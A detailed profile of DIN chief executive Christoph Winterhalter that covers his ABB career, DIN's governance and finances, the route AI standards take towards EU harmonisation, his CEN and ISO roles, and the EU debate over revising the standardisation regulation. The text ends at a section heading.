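# Christoph Winterhalter: his career from ABB to the head of the German standards institute DIN

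## Who is Christoph Winterhalter, and what does the head of DIN do?

Christoph Winterhalter is a German industry manager who has run DIN (Deutsches Institut für Normung), Germany's national standards body, since July 2016. Before that, he had worked at the engineering group ABB since 1995, first in engineering jobs and finally as head of a worldwide automation business. While running DIN, he has also held elected policy offices in CEN, the European standards organisation for general subjects, and in ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. DIN's web page *Executive Board* still listed him as chairman of the Executive Board, and so DIN's chief executive, in July 2026.

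### What DIN is and who pays for it

A standard is a document in which interested parties agree on requirements or methods for products, services or processes. Probably the most familiar German example is DIN 476, which set the A series of paper sizes in 1922 and which ISO adopted in 1975 as ISO 216. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, but a supplier has little choice if all its customers require the same standard in their contracts.

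DIN, founded in 1917, is a private non-profit association based in Berlin. Outside experts supply the content of the standards, while DIN's employees organise the committees and oversee the procedure. Under the committee rules that took effect in July 2025 (DIN, 2025), each expert must be authorised by an organisation and represents that organisation's views and interests in the committee.

DIN had 4,193 members on 30 April 2026, all of them companies, associations or other organisations, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). In June 2026, DIN and DKE (2026) put the number of experts at around 40,000. (DKE is the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technology standards, which DIN runs with the engineering association VDE.) A DIN brochure that was online in March 2026 lists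 599 employees and 68 standards committees. The latest available count of the standards themselves is from 2023, when there were 34,918, including 1,723 published that year, according to DIN's key-figures sheet *Das Geschäftsjahr 2023*.

DIN names the sale of standards, publications and services as its main source of finance. It took in 95.7 million euros in 2023, by its provisional accounts, of which 56.2 million came from its own earnings. Industry paid 17.0 million for projects, public bodies paid 13.2 million (just under 14 per cent of the total), and members paid 9.2 million in fees. A DIN leaflet on its finances shows the same public share in a chart but gives "around 9%" in the text, which does not match the 2023 amounts. For 2025 the lobby register gives only a ranking, with business activity first and public grants ahead of membership fees.

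DIN's dependence on selling standards has become a legal risk. On 5 March 2024 the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to four European standards that companies use to show they comply with EU law. DIN sells the German editions of such standards, so wider free access could reduce its largest source of income.

DIN's official standing rests on a 1975 contract with the Federal Republic, but it is not a government agency. Sibylle Gabler (2019) summarised the terms in *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*, slides she wrote as DIN's head of government relations. The state recognises DIN as the national standards organisation and as Germany's representative in non-governmental international standards bodies. In return, DIN gives priority to projects in the public interest and keeps its procedures fair enough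 for weaker parties to take part. According to the German standardisation strategy, in DKE's 2017 version, the government and DIN shape the framework together, but the standards work itself is self-governed.

Even so, German ministries fund some of DIN's work. In 2025 the justice and consumer ministry gave just under a million euros towards the office of DIN's consumer council, and the environment ministry gave about 1.35 million for environmental work, some of it in the standards committees. DIN also lobbies ministries and members of parliament to refer to standards when they write laws. It spent a little over 1.1 million euros on lobbying that year, and the Bundestag lists Winterhalter among the eleven people who lobby for it in person.

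### How a German position on AI travels

One German committee, for example, deals with artificial intelligence at the national, European and international levels. This committee, NA 043-01-42, belongs to DIN's standards committee for information technology. DIN calls it a mirror committee, meaning that it follows the work of bodies abroad and forms the German view of it.

The German AI committee's international counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which CEN and its electrotechnical sister organisation CENELEC founded in June 2021. Gabler described the German committee in 2019, when Europe had a focus group on AI instead of JTC 21. The committee had 36 active experts that May, well above the usual ceiling of 21. They came from business, research, public bodies, occupational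 safety and consumer protection.

When SC 42 drafts a standard, such as the one on AI risk management it was working on in 2019, the German mirror committee discusses the draft and agrees on comments. It chooses delegates to present the German position at the subcommittee's meetings and sends experts to the working groups that write the text. In 2019, Germany had 12 delegates for SC 42 and 10 for its working group on trustworthiness, which was responsible for the risk management project. Experts who do not travel can still contribute through the committee, which also decides whether Germany votes to accept or reject the finished text. DIN is the German member of ISO, but it does not override the experts with a view of its own.

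The experts must reach that decision by consensus, which under DIN's rules does not require unanimity. A committee has consensus once nobody maintains a substantiated objection. If resistance persists, the committee must record in the minutes what it tried and why it failed. In justified exceptions, the experts may then vote in writing on the content of a standard, and a simple majority of those voting decides. If that also fails, the committee must consider a different kind of document, such as a technical specification, and hear its advisory board as mediator. The last resorts are to stop the national project or, on a European or international draft, to abstain, which can leave Germany without a say. DIN's management has no casting vote to break the deadlock.

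The European route works similarly. Experts who want to join JTC 21 apply through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a question-and-answer page on standards for the AI Act. The workload can be heavy. DIN reported that in 2025 the German information technology committee was working on four European standardisation requests at once, covering AI, data spaces, digital product passports and cybersecurity.

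Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, European committees can adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission prefers to build on international work where it fits. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that helps organisations set up a management system for AI, did not fit because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system required by the EU's AI Act. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard.

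### How a standard acquires legal effect

That new text is meant to become a harmonised standard, a European standard made at the Commission's request that can carry legal weight. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to such standards.

The process begins when the Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which specifies the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including risk management, the quality of datasets, record keeping, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers and can point out early where a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

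The national members of CEN and CENELEC then vote on the draft. The mirror committee decides whether Germany accepts or rejects it, as it does for international standards. If the members approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and DIN issues a German edition with the prefix DIN EN.

A published standard gains legal effect under the AI Act only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the substance of the standard meets the Act's requirements. An annex maps the clauses of the standard to those requirements. After the citation, a provider who follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may still demonstrate compliance in some other way, but must then make the whole case without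 that presumption. The first harmonised standards for the AI Act were due from CEN and CENELEC in 2026.

Volunteers in a private committee can thus decide, in practice, how much a company must do to satisfy a public law through the text they write. The Commission's review is the main check on that. The rules may change, as CEN and CENELEC wrote in their report for 2025 that they were preparing for a revision of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation.

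### What the chief executive controls

Winterhalter's formal powers are over the organisation that supports the committees. Under DIN's *Satzung* (2025), the association's statutes, the Executive Board manages DIN's business and is responsible for its proper conduct in technical, organisational and commercial matters. The board can have up to three members, and in April 2026 it had two, Winterhalter and the finance chief Daniel Schmidt. Either can sign for DIN alone. The organisation chart from DIN (2026) shows departments for standardisation, international affairs, external relations and IT under them, as well as the subsidiaries DIN Media and DIN Solutions, which handle publication.

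Under the committee rules, working committees write and adopt the standards, choose the German delegates and decide the German vote. Members of the Executive Board may attend any committee meeting and read all the papers, but they have no vote on the text. So even with "technical" responsibility, Winterhalter would have to persuade the experts like anyone else if he wanted, for example, a stricter clause on human oversight in an AI standard.

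Winterhalter has more influence over the conditions in which the committees work. A member of the Executive Board appoints and dismisses the manager of each committee's office, after consulting the committee's chair. The board, or a senior manager acting for it, approves the office's annual budget. A board member can start the process of founding a new committee, and can settle a dispute between two committees if DIN's technical coordination board has not produced an agreement. The committees' advisory boards must take the Executive Board's recommendations into account when they draw up their work programmes, but need not follow every one. Together, these powers allow a chief executive to make a subject a priority, find staff and money for it, and argue for it with ministries. They are weaker over external committees such as DKE, whose employees work for VDE and which has its own agreement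 with DIN.

Winterhalter answers to the Presidium on strategy and money. It has up to 46 unpaid members. DIN's member organisations elect up to 36 of them, and the Presidium can appoint up to ten more. They are supposed to represent the groups with an interest in standards, including public administration. The Presidium sets the principles of business and financial policy, appoints and dismisses the Executive Board, and keeps a list of transactions for which the board needs consent. Winterhalter attends its meetings as an adviser without a vote. He can propose a direction for DIN and run the organisation accordingly, but only within the principles the Presidium sets.

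DIN's president is Ulrich Stoll, though English readers may easily assume it is Winterhalter. The Presidium elects the president from among its members for three years and can re-elect him twice. The office is unpaid, while the Executive Board works full time for a salary. DIN describes the president as its highest representative and oversight body. He chairs the Presidium, chooses the Executive Board's chairman from among the board's members, and signs the board members' employment contracts.

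The two posts overlap in representation. Stoll formally represents DIN at home and abroad, but Winterhalter has sat for Germany on CEN's Administrative Board and the ISO Council since 2017. Their duties within DIN are more clearly separated. For the members' meeting of 3 June 2026, DIN (2026) scheduled Stoll to give the president's report and Winterhalter and Schmidt to account for the management. The members were then to vote on discharging the president and the Presidium, which means formally approving their conduct in office. The agenda included no such vote on Winterhalter because, under the statutes, the Presidium discharges the Executive Board.

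## What did he do in industry, and why did DIN choose him?

Winterhalter came to DIN from ABB, a Zurich-based group that makes equipment for electricity supply and industrial automation. ABB (2016) reported about 135,000 employees in about 100 countries in June 2016, the month before he changed jobs. He had joined ABB in 1995, according to ANSI's *People on the Move* (2016), a notice of his appointment from the American National Standards Institute, DIN's counterpart in the United States. Neither the notice nor DIN's biography of him gives his subject, university or degree.

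### From robots to plant control

His first jobs at ABB were in engineering, research and development, and product management. He worked in Germany, Norway and the United States, but DIN does not date these jobs or name the products.

He then became manager of the business unit for robot automation and robotics products in Germany. Industrial robots are mostly jointed arms that weld, paint, lift or assemble. *Erfolgsgeschichte* (Marshall and Bredin, 2008), a history of the business in ABB's own magazine, describes how the work changed over 35 years. Early robots worked alone on simple, monotonous tasks in dangerous surroundings. By 2008, several synchronised robots could share a complex task in one production cell, so a supplier had to deliver the robots and also plan how they would work together.

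Carmakers were important customers for such cells. ABB Robotics' customer magazine *Automotive* (2009) describes robots doing roller hemming (folding the edge of one metal panel over another) at a VW plant in Germany and helping to save paint at PSA Peugeot Citroën in France. DIN does not say what year Winterhalter took over the German robot business, so it is unclear whether he was involved in the VW job.

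In 2010 he moved to ABB's corporate research as director of its German research centre. The centre was in Ladenburg, in south-western Germany, and belonged to the group's international research network, according to a December 2009 ABB company profile. It now has about 90 scientists and engineers from 18 countries in two departments, one for control technology and automation components and the other for digitalisation and software. Their subjects include industrial data analysis and artificial intelligence, though the centre's work under Winterhalter may have been different.

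At the end of 2013 ABB promoted him to head of its global machinery controls and automation business. The typical product in this field is the programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that reads a machine's sensors and switches its motors and valves in response. While he held the post or shortly afterwards, ABB released a powerful one, the AC500 PM595, which could coordinate the motion of a very large number of motor-driven axes and do the trigonometry for a robot arm in real time (ManufacturingTomorrow, 2015). The trade announcement *ABB announces powerful AC500 PM595 PLC* lists wind turbines, cranes, mining hoists and driverless transport vehicles among its uses. The controller was made for machinery, so it probably came from Winterhalter's business, but the reports do not connect him with it.

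This business built standards into its products. ABB also sold a safety controller, the AC500-S, for functions that protect people, such as detecting robot collisions. Programmers could write its code in structured text, a language defined in the international standard IEC 61131-3, according to Control Engineering's *EC*, a 2014 awards entry. An engineer who has learned the language on another manufacturer's controller can therefore apply much of that knowledge to ABB's.

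After running the machinery business, Winterhalter held one more post at ABB, which DIN's biography omits. According to ANSI, when DIN announced his appointment he was a group vice president for control technologies and led the control systems business in Central Europe. He must have taken that job between the end of 2013 and April 2016. ANSI does not explain why he moved from a worldwide business to a regional one.

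Control technologies belonged to ABB's process automation division, as Control Global's *ABB's Schulz named FieldComm Group chairman* (2016) shows. A machine controller might run a single crane, but this division's control systems ran whole plants that process materials continuously or in batches. The main product was System 800xA, and the customers included makers of speciality chemicals, food and drinks, according to Thomasnet's *ABB Appoints Daniel Huber Business Unit Manager, Open Control Systems* (2009). By 2016 Winterhalter had therefore managed automation businesses for both factories that make separate objects and plants that process materials.

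### A patent on where to put the fence

The most detailed public evidence of Winterhalter's technical work is a robot safety patent, *Method and system for designing and checking safety zones of a robot* (Kock, Loeschner and colleagues, 2012), which lists him as one of five inventors. ABB filed the application in Europe on 30 September 2006, before he moved to research. The European Patent Office's *Method and system for designing and verifying safety areas* (2011) records the European grant on 6 April 2011 and the American one on 4 December 2012.

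The patent deals with how to determine the space a robot's arm can sweep through, which anyone installing a robot must know to keep people out of its way. The installer can build a fence beyond the farthest point the robot could reach, which is safe but wastes floor space if the robot's job uses only part of that reach. The installer can instead simulate the job on a computer and draw the boundary around the simulated path. But earlier simulations of this kind followed only the geometry of the path and did not account for the arm overshooting after a stop command, possibly into the space where someone is standing.

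Kock and colleagues add the overshoot to the simulation. The user loads or builds a virtual robot cell in RobotStudio, ABB's simulation program, which runs on an ordinary desktop or laptop. The cell receives the settings of a safety controller, the device that monitors a real robot's limits. The user also creates or adjusts the safety zones, which the robot must not enter. The program then moves the virtual robot along its programmed path.

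At selected points on the path, the program calculates a braking path, the route the arm would take from the stop command to a standstill. The calculation can allow for the arm's speed at that point and for the size, position and orientation of its tool. The program combines all the braking paths with the farthest position the robot reaches on its normal path to get the movement zone, the whole space the robot could occupy if someone stopped it at any of those points.

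The last step is a collision test between the movement zone and the safety zone. If they do not touch, the program saves the settings or sends them directly to the real robot's control system. If they do, the user changes the safety zone, the robot's path or its speed, and repeats the test.

A simple calculation illustrates why braking matters (the numbers are invented and do not come from the patent). Suppose an arm is moving straight towards a fence at 2 m/s. The brakes take effect 0.1 s after the stop command and slow the arm by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

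2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 5) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 m

A fence 0.3 m beyond the programmed path is therefore too close, even though a drawing of the path alone would show it as clear. The user could move the fence more than 0.6 m away, which takes up floor space, turn the path away from the fence, or slow the robot down. At 1 m/s the arm travels 0.1 m during the delay and 0.1 m while braking, so it stops after 0.2 m and the fence can stay where it is. But if the arm holds a tool that sticks out 0.15 m farther than the user modelled, the tool reaches 0.35 m and hits the fence. This is why the patent requires the calculation to include the tool.

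The inventors also had a commercial aim, since a smaller safe area makes an installation cheaper. ABB used the same argument to sell SafeMove, a safety controller for its robots. According to an ABB article, SafeMove is a separate computer in the robot's control cabinet that independently calculates the arm's position and periodically tests the brakes. In its data sheet *SafeMove* (2010), ABB Robotics promises savings in floor space from restricting the robot's range and further savings from limiting its speed. The patent does not name SafeMove, so it is unclear how closely the two were related.

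The patent also does not show who contributed what, so Winterhalter's name on it is good evidence that he took part in technical work on robot safety, but not that he came up with the braking calculation himself.

Patent Leaderboard's *Christoph Winterhalter* lists two more American patents under his name. One, with Björn Matthias and Hao Ding, is about controlling a robot system. The other, with Rainer Drath, Mario Hoernicke and Sönke Kock, is about monitoring a production line and diagnosing its faults. Both date from 2018, more than a year after Winterhalter joined DIN, because a patent office can take years to decide on an application.

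### Industrie 4.0 and the associations

While Winterhalter ran ABB's research centre, German industry was taking up the idea of Industrie 4.0, the linking of machines, products and software in manufacturing through data networks. DIN's introduction to the subject, *Industry 4.0*, describes it as a merging of virtual worlds with real production that requires mechanical engineering, logistics and IT to work together worldwide.

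That is difficult without standards. For example, when a motor from one manufacturer sends its temperature to maintenance software from another, the software must be able to determine which number is the temperature, whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and which motor sent it. Two companies can agree on this themselves, but a factory with equipment from fifty suppliers would need many such agreements.

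Winterhalter took part in this work through industry bodies. From 2012 he sat on the executive board of the GMA, the measurement and automation technology society run jointly by the engineering associations VDI and VDE. The GMA has a technical committee on Industrie 4.0 and another on how its components exchange meaning, according to *GMA VDI/VDE-Gesellschaft Mess- und Automatisierungstechnik*, the research institute ifak's list of the posts its members hold there.

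ANSI adds that he worked closely with ZVEI, the association of the German electrical industry, and with the Plattform Industrie 4.0, but does not mention him holding a position in either. According to a brochure from ZVEI (2017), its automation branch had a steering group on Industrie 4.0 and counted the GMA among its partner organisations. The Plattform was more political, because the federal ministers for economics and research, Sigmar Gabriel and Johanna Wanka, led it.

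DIN was already working with the same group. On 20 April 2016, it announced the publication of DIN SPEC 91345, which contains a reference architecture that the Plattform had developed (DIN, 2016). The architecture classifies any part of a networked factory by its level, from a single product up to the connected world outside the company; by its stage of life, from design to use; and by its layer, from the physical object to the business process it serves. It was meant to give the IT, automation and mechanical engineering industries a common understanding, so that a software developer and a machine builder could classify the same device in the same way.

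### The appointment

Winterhalter's predecessor, Torsten Bahke, had also treated Industrie 4.0 as a priority. On 24 July 2015, DIN (2015) announced an agreement with the Industrial Internet Consortium, an international organisation with more than 180 members, to identify the standards that networked industry would need. The consortium would contribute requirements from its test installations. In the English announcement, *Industry 4.0*, Bahke, still chairman of the Executive Board, called coordinated standardisation an essential factor for success.

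Bahke retired later that year. DIN named Winterhalter as his successor in the spring of 2016, and he started on 1 July, at least six months after Bahke left. ANSI, which reported the choice in April, does not name anyone who led DIN in the meantime.

In the same notice, Albert Dürr, then DIN's president, explained the decision by praising Winterhalter's "proven track record in automation technology and Industry 4.0 issues". He said that Winterhalter's broad experience and varied network would help DIN strengthen its position as a partner for German industry and as a leader on digitalisation. Dürr also said that DIN had already reached important milestones in Industry 4.0, logistics and the shift to new energy sources, and would continue on this path under Winterhalter.

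These statements come from an organisation welcoming its new chief executive, and they contain no information about other candidates or any disagreement over the choice. But they fit what DIN was doing at the time. DIN gave Industrie 4.0 the most prominent place among its exhibits at the Hanover Fair from 25 to 29 April 2016, ahead of smart cities and electric vehicles (DIN, 2016). Before Winterhalter arrived, Hövel's *DIN-Strategie 2016* had described a programme in DIN's strategy for its publishing house, then called Beuth, to extend its digital infrastructure and introduce new business models. Dürr was therefore looking for someone to continue digitalisation that was already under way.

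The network Dürr mentioned probably mattered as much as Winterhalter's technical knowledge. DIN relies on companies for experts and income. Winterhalter had sold robots and control systems and sat on the board of an automation society, so he knew many of these companies well.

Neither ANSI's notice nor DIN's biography mentions Winterhalter sitting on a standards committee or holding a post in a standards organisation before 2016, though he may well have dealt with standards throughout his time at ABB. The published case for choosing him is based on his experience in industry and digitalisation. DIN describes his task as "driving customer orientation and digital transformation within the standardization system".

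## What has he done in the European and international standards bodies?

Winterhalter's job at DIN soon led to posts in the European and international organisations to which DIN belongs. In 2017, his first full year there, he was elected to CEN's Administrative Board and the ISO Council, according to CEN and CENELEC's *About CEN*. He was CEN's Vice-President Policy from January 2018 to the end of 2021, held the same post at ISO from 2022 to the end of 2025, and has held the CEN post again since then.

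### The first four years at CEN

CEN's members elected him Vice-President Policy from 1 January 2018. His term was due to end on 31 December 2019, so he must have won a second one. According to DIN's *Winterhalter elected Vice-President Policy of CEN*, his job was to help CEN's president develop and carry out its political and strategic goals. He also chaired the Administrative Board's Consultation Committee, which deals with policy and international relations, and kept members and other interested parties informed about both.

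DIN also reported that he was taking over from Rüdiger Marquardt, a colleague on DIN's Executive Board. This conflicts with CEN's own list, which has Scott Steedman of the British standards body BSI as Vice-President Policy from 2013 to 2017. Marquardt may have held a different post at CEN, in which case DIN meant only that one German officer was following another.

The office carries little power over the content of standards. CEN has separate vice-presidents for technical matters and for finance, and the technical one chairs the Technical Board, where each country has one representative. CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) shows this board at the top of technical decision-making, above the technical committees and their working groups. If two committees both wanted to write a standard for hydrogen valves, the dispute would probably go to the Technical Board,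 not to Winterhalter. His committee was the place to discuss how closely CEN should work with a foreign standards body, and the most sensitive case was China.

### The China task force

While he was CEN's vice-president, Winterhalter headed a joint CEN-CENELEC task force on China. According to DIN, the task force's purpose was strategic cooperation with the Standardization Administration of China (SAC).

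Unlike DIN, SAC is a government agency. It is responsible for China's national standards, some of which are mandatory. Ministries, local authorities, associations and companies write other standards, all of them voluntary. A reform in 2017 gave the market a larger role and brought the system closer to the European model, but DIN still calls the national government the driving force. The Europeans on the task force came from bodies like DIN, which can promise to cooperate but cannot commit their governments to anything.

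One of Winterhalter's meetings with SAC took place alongside a standardisation strategy symposium in China. SAC's head, Tian Shihong, received him and Teigeler, his counterpart from DKE, to discuss German-Chinese cooperation. China was then working on a research project called "China Standards 2035", and DIN and DKE presented the German standardisation strategy and their work on Industrie 4.0. Because they were there as the German bodies, the visit is better evidence of Winterhalter's access to SAC than of what the European task force did.

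DIN's main argument for cooperation is trade. A manufacturer that sells the same pump in Germany and China may have to build and test two versions if the national standards differ. If both countries adopt the same ISO standard, one version can be enough. DIN also hopes that regular contact will build trust and help each side understand the other's system. EEAS's *Annual EU-China Standardization Event held in Beijing* records that the EU delegation also favours cooperation and sees international standards as the best way to achieve it, but considers a level playing field essential.

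European policymakers worry that a government gives its own industry a head start when it promotes that industry's methods as international standards. Its companies already build to the standard, while their competitors have to redesign their products. Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, made the general point in October 2026, without naming China, that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow" (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

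Some scholars think this worry is overdone. In his talk *Cooperation and Contestation*, Fuchs (2024), a researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, pointed out that people from the rich industrial countries still hold most of the leading positions in ISO and IEC committees and working groups. He contrasted the principle of openness with the reality of an "exclusive club". This is good evidence against the view that China already runs international standardisation, but it does not show how quickly the balance is changing.

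The clearest result that might be connected with the task force is a new cooperation agreement that CEN and CENELEC signed with SAC after Winterhalter had left his CEN office. It was signed on 22 September 2022, during ISO's general meeting in Abu Dhabi, by Elena Santiago Cid, director general of CEN and CENELEC, and Xie Jun, from China's market regulator, for SAC. According to CEN and CENELEC (2022), both sides reaffirmed that they would prioritise the international system led by ISO and IEC. They also agreed to exchange information, meet regularly, train experts and support talks between the EU and the Chinese government on regulation. The announcement doesn't mention Winterhalter or the task force. It also names no standard that China promised to adopt, so it is hard to tell how much European exporters gained.

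The contacts have since extended to AI. *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Strengthens Engagement with China on AI Standardization at WAIC* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) reports that members of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, met SAC's AI committee and a Chinese electronics standards institute at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. They compared their regulatory frameworks and looked for ways to cooperate, such as on testing. The 2022 agreement runs for five years and can continue for another five, so the decision on whether to extend it falls in 2027, while Winterhalter is again CEN's Vice-President Policy.

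### Four years at ISO

ISO's General Assembly elected Winterhalter on 23 September 2021. He took office in January 2022, initially for two years, and stayed for four. The assembly, where the national members meet, is ISO's highest authority, and the Council governs between its meetings. The president chairs both. Winterhalter was responsible for strategy and governance, but he needed the support of the Council and the members to change ISO's direction. DIN was one of ISO's 164 members when the assembly elected him.

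His main task as vice-president was to put ISO Strategy 2030 into practice. ISO had published the strategy in March 2021, six months before his election. He already sat on the Council by then and may have helped to shape it. "Now is the time to implement it together," he said after the vote.

DIN's *Christoph Winterhalter elected as ISO-Vice President Policy* (2021) summarises the strategy in three parts. ISO wanted to identify global challenges early and work out how standards could help. It also wanted to learn more about what users of standards need, including formats other than text documents, such as standards that software can read, and to involve everyone with an interest before a committee starts to write, at what it calls the pre-normative stage. Researchers and manufacturers working on a new type of battery, for instance, could agree early on how to measure its lifetime, instead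 of arriving at the committee with incompatible test results.

Winterhalter was to focus in particular on promoting and speeding up the digital transformation of ISO's processes and results, which covers both how experts draft standards and what customers receive. He was also to focus on linking ISO's activities more closely to the United Nations' sustainability criteria.

The digital part was still unfinished when his four years as ISO vice-president ended at the end of 2025, to judge by the work he took on next. Since January 2026 he has chaired ISO's advisory group on IT strategy and a joint ISO and IEC committee on SMART standards, which software can read and apply. CEN and CENELEC describe this work as "building the foundation" for a change from selling documents to selling customised digital services.

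Ulrika Francke gave a similar picture in June 2026 in DIN's interview *Shaping the Future of European Standardization*. She had been ISO's president in 2023 and 2024, during Winterhalter's vice-presidency, and had become CEN's president in March. She said that standards organisations still needed to reform, work faster and become more digital, and described SMART standards as something "we are working on" globally. DIN's and CEN's biographies of Winterhalter list no specific result of his on the sustainability goals or the earlier involvement of interested parties.

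### Back at CEN, and the argument over the EU's rules

In January 2026, Winterhalter returned to his old CEN office for two years. Olivier Peyrat, head of the French standards body AFNOR, had held it in the meantime. Peyrat and Steedman both stayed on the Administrative Board, which now has 13 members, including the president and the three vice-presidents.

Francke's programme for CEN is called the Long-Term Vision. She hoped CEN would use its annual meeting in Cyprus in June 2026 to make the decisions on which to build the programme, and she expected the results by 2027. But the future of European standardisation also depends on the revision of Regulation 1025/2012, which applies to the three official organisations: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI.

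The revision began with an evaluation in July 2025 and a public consultation that autumn. EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that Commission official Guillaume Roty, at a hearing in March 2026, called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's plan for the European economy. CEN and CENELEC supported revising the regulation together with the EU's general rules on product safety and market surveillance. Their *European Product Act*, a summary of their views from January, asked for a package of two laws, one of them a revised standardisation regulation.

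Speed soon became the main point of dispute. When Séjourné met the European Parliament's internal market committee on 24 March, speakers referred to standards taking eight years. CEN and CENELEC challenged that figure in a written reply. They accepted that the process should be more efficient but wanted a factual account of where the time goes. They also argued that some improvements depended on the Commission and others.

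*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission published its proposal on 6 October 2026. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself. Companies could use interim results to show that they comply with the law while a full standard is in progress. In urgent or highly specialised cases, organisations other than the three official ones could contribute to the technical work.

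A company with a new kind of battery and no harmonised standard to follow might then be able to rely on an interim text or a specification from an outside organisation, instead of waiting for one or making the whole case for its product itself.

CEN and CENELEC replied within two days. They support faster standardisation but fear that several parts of the proposal would weaken and fragment the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), an Italian news summary. Their argument is based on participation through the national bodies. If an industry consortium or the Commission writes the decisive text, a small manufacturer in Latvia may have no comparable way to take part.

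The two organisations issued this position in their own names, and it is unclear how much of it is Winterhalter's. He is responsible for policy at CEN, so he probably had a part in it. The programme for DIN's members' meeting in June included an outlook on the revision, but his own published remarks are more general. On World Standards Day in October 2025, DIN, DKE and the engineering association VDI asked the German government to use standards systematically in its modernisation programme. Winterhalter said on that occasion, "Standards create practical solutions instead of additional bureaucracy". VDE's *DIN, DKE, and VDI demand* (2025) also quotes him as saying that standards make laws understandable. This fits CEN's defence of the existing partnership, but he was talking about German administration, not the EU proposal.

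The Commission holds the main opposing view, that the present system cannot keep up with new technology and that Europe will end up following standards written elsewhere. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. She accepted that the 2012 regulation had largely succeeded, but argued that it had adapted too little to fast-moving technologies. She also argued that the system needed to recognise how much European software is now open source. Developers who already work together in open projects could find it easier to take part in standard-setting through the outside organisations that worry CEN.

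After recent rulings by the European Court of Justice, the Commission wants to create repositories that give free access to standards developed under EU law. That could reduce DIN's sales, so Winterhalter has an interest in the outcome as DIN's chief executive as well as a CEN officer. His SMART committee's work may help replace some of the lost revenue, because companies might pay for a service that applies a standard in their design software even if the text were free.

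Consumer and small-business groups do not fully support either side. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wanted focused amendments instead of an overhaul, which is close to CEN's view. But it also wanted the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with EU law, as set out in CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. The proposal would oblige the European and national bodies to ensure that smaller companies can participate effectively. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which the small-business organisation SBS published with two other associations on 3 December, welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text before it can become law.

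## How did digitalisation and AI become priorities at DIN?

Digitalisation was already part of DIN's strategy when Winterhalter arrived in 2016, and DIN's president expected him to take it further. AI became a priority about three years later, after the German government made standards part of its AI strategy and planned a joint project with DIN.

### From documents to data

Because DIN depends on selling standards, the digital plans of its publishing house, Beuth Verlag (now DIN Media), matter to the whole organisation. According to DIN's *Dominik Grau wird neuer Geschäftsführer des Beuth Verlags* (2019), Grau joined Marion Winkenbach at the head of Beuth in October 2019 to advance its strategy and digital development. He came from the media business, where he had run technology websites, including pcwelt.de, and coordinated the digital transformation of a German publisher's North American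 business. Winterhalter called him an ideal managing director for Beuth's future and expected him to play a large part in its digital development.

Participation in standards work has also moved partly online. Experts who wanted to help with the second edition of DIN's AI Roadmap in 2022 registered on DIN.ONE, its collaboration platform. Civic Coding's *Standards für KI* (2024), a short paper from an initiative of three German ministries, explains that anyone can propose a new standard online free of charge. Companies can look up current projects in DIN's "standardization monitor" and register to comment on drafts, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*, a guide from the federal agency that regulates Germany's networks. These services make it easier to reach a committee, but committees still produce texts for people to read.

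Machine-readable standards would change the product itself. Suppose a standard allows slots of at most 6 mm in a machine's safety guard wherever the guard is less than 20 mm from a moving part (the numbers are invented). In a PDF, an engineer has to find this sentence, notice the condition, measure the slot in the drawing and compare it with the limit.

In a machine-readable version, the publisher also stores each part of the requirement as separate data: the property (slot width), the comparison (at most), the value (6), the unit (millimetres), the condition (less than 20 mm from a moving part), and the clause and edition they come from. Design software can then check the requirement against measurements from the computer model of the machine. An 8 mm slot 15 mm from a moving part is too wide, so the software marks the guard before anyone builds it. If the committee later lowers the limit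 to 5 mm, the company can recheck all its old designs in one run.

This is difficult, partly because the software has to recognise that the part a designer named "cover plate 3" is what the standard calls a guard. The standard and the design program therefore need a common vocabulary. Many requirements also contain no number. A program can compare 8 with 6, but it is much less clear how it should check whether a manual is "adequate". Someone also has to check that the data and the sentence mean the same thing, since a customer's contract may refer to the standard as a whole.

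In the foreword to DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Winterhalter and the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster proposed using AI to create, distribute and apply standards. This would help DIN move from standards that software can only read to ones it can interpret and verify. They expected this use of AI to add significantly to the 17 billion euros they said standards already save Germany each year, but did not estimate by how much.

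DIN Media was still selling new drafts as documents in 2026, when Winterhalter took over the SMART standards committee at ISO and IEC. DIN's project page *AI Risk Management*, which covers a planned European standard, offers an English edition from June 2026 and a German and English edition from October.

### The AI Roadmap

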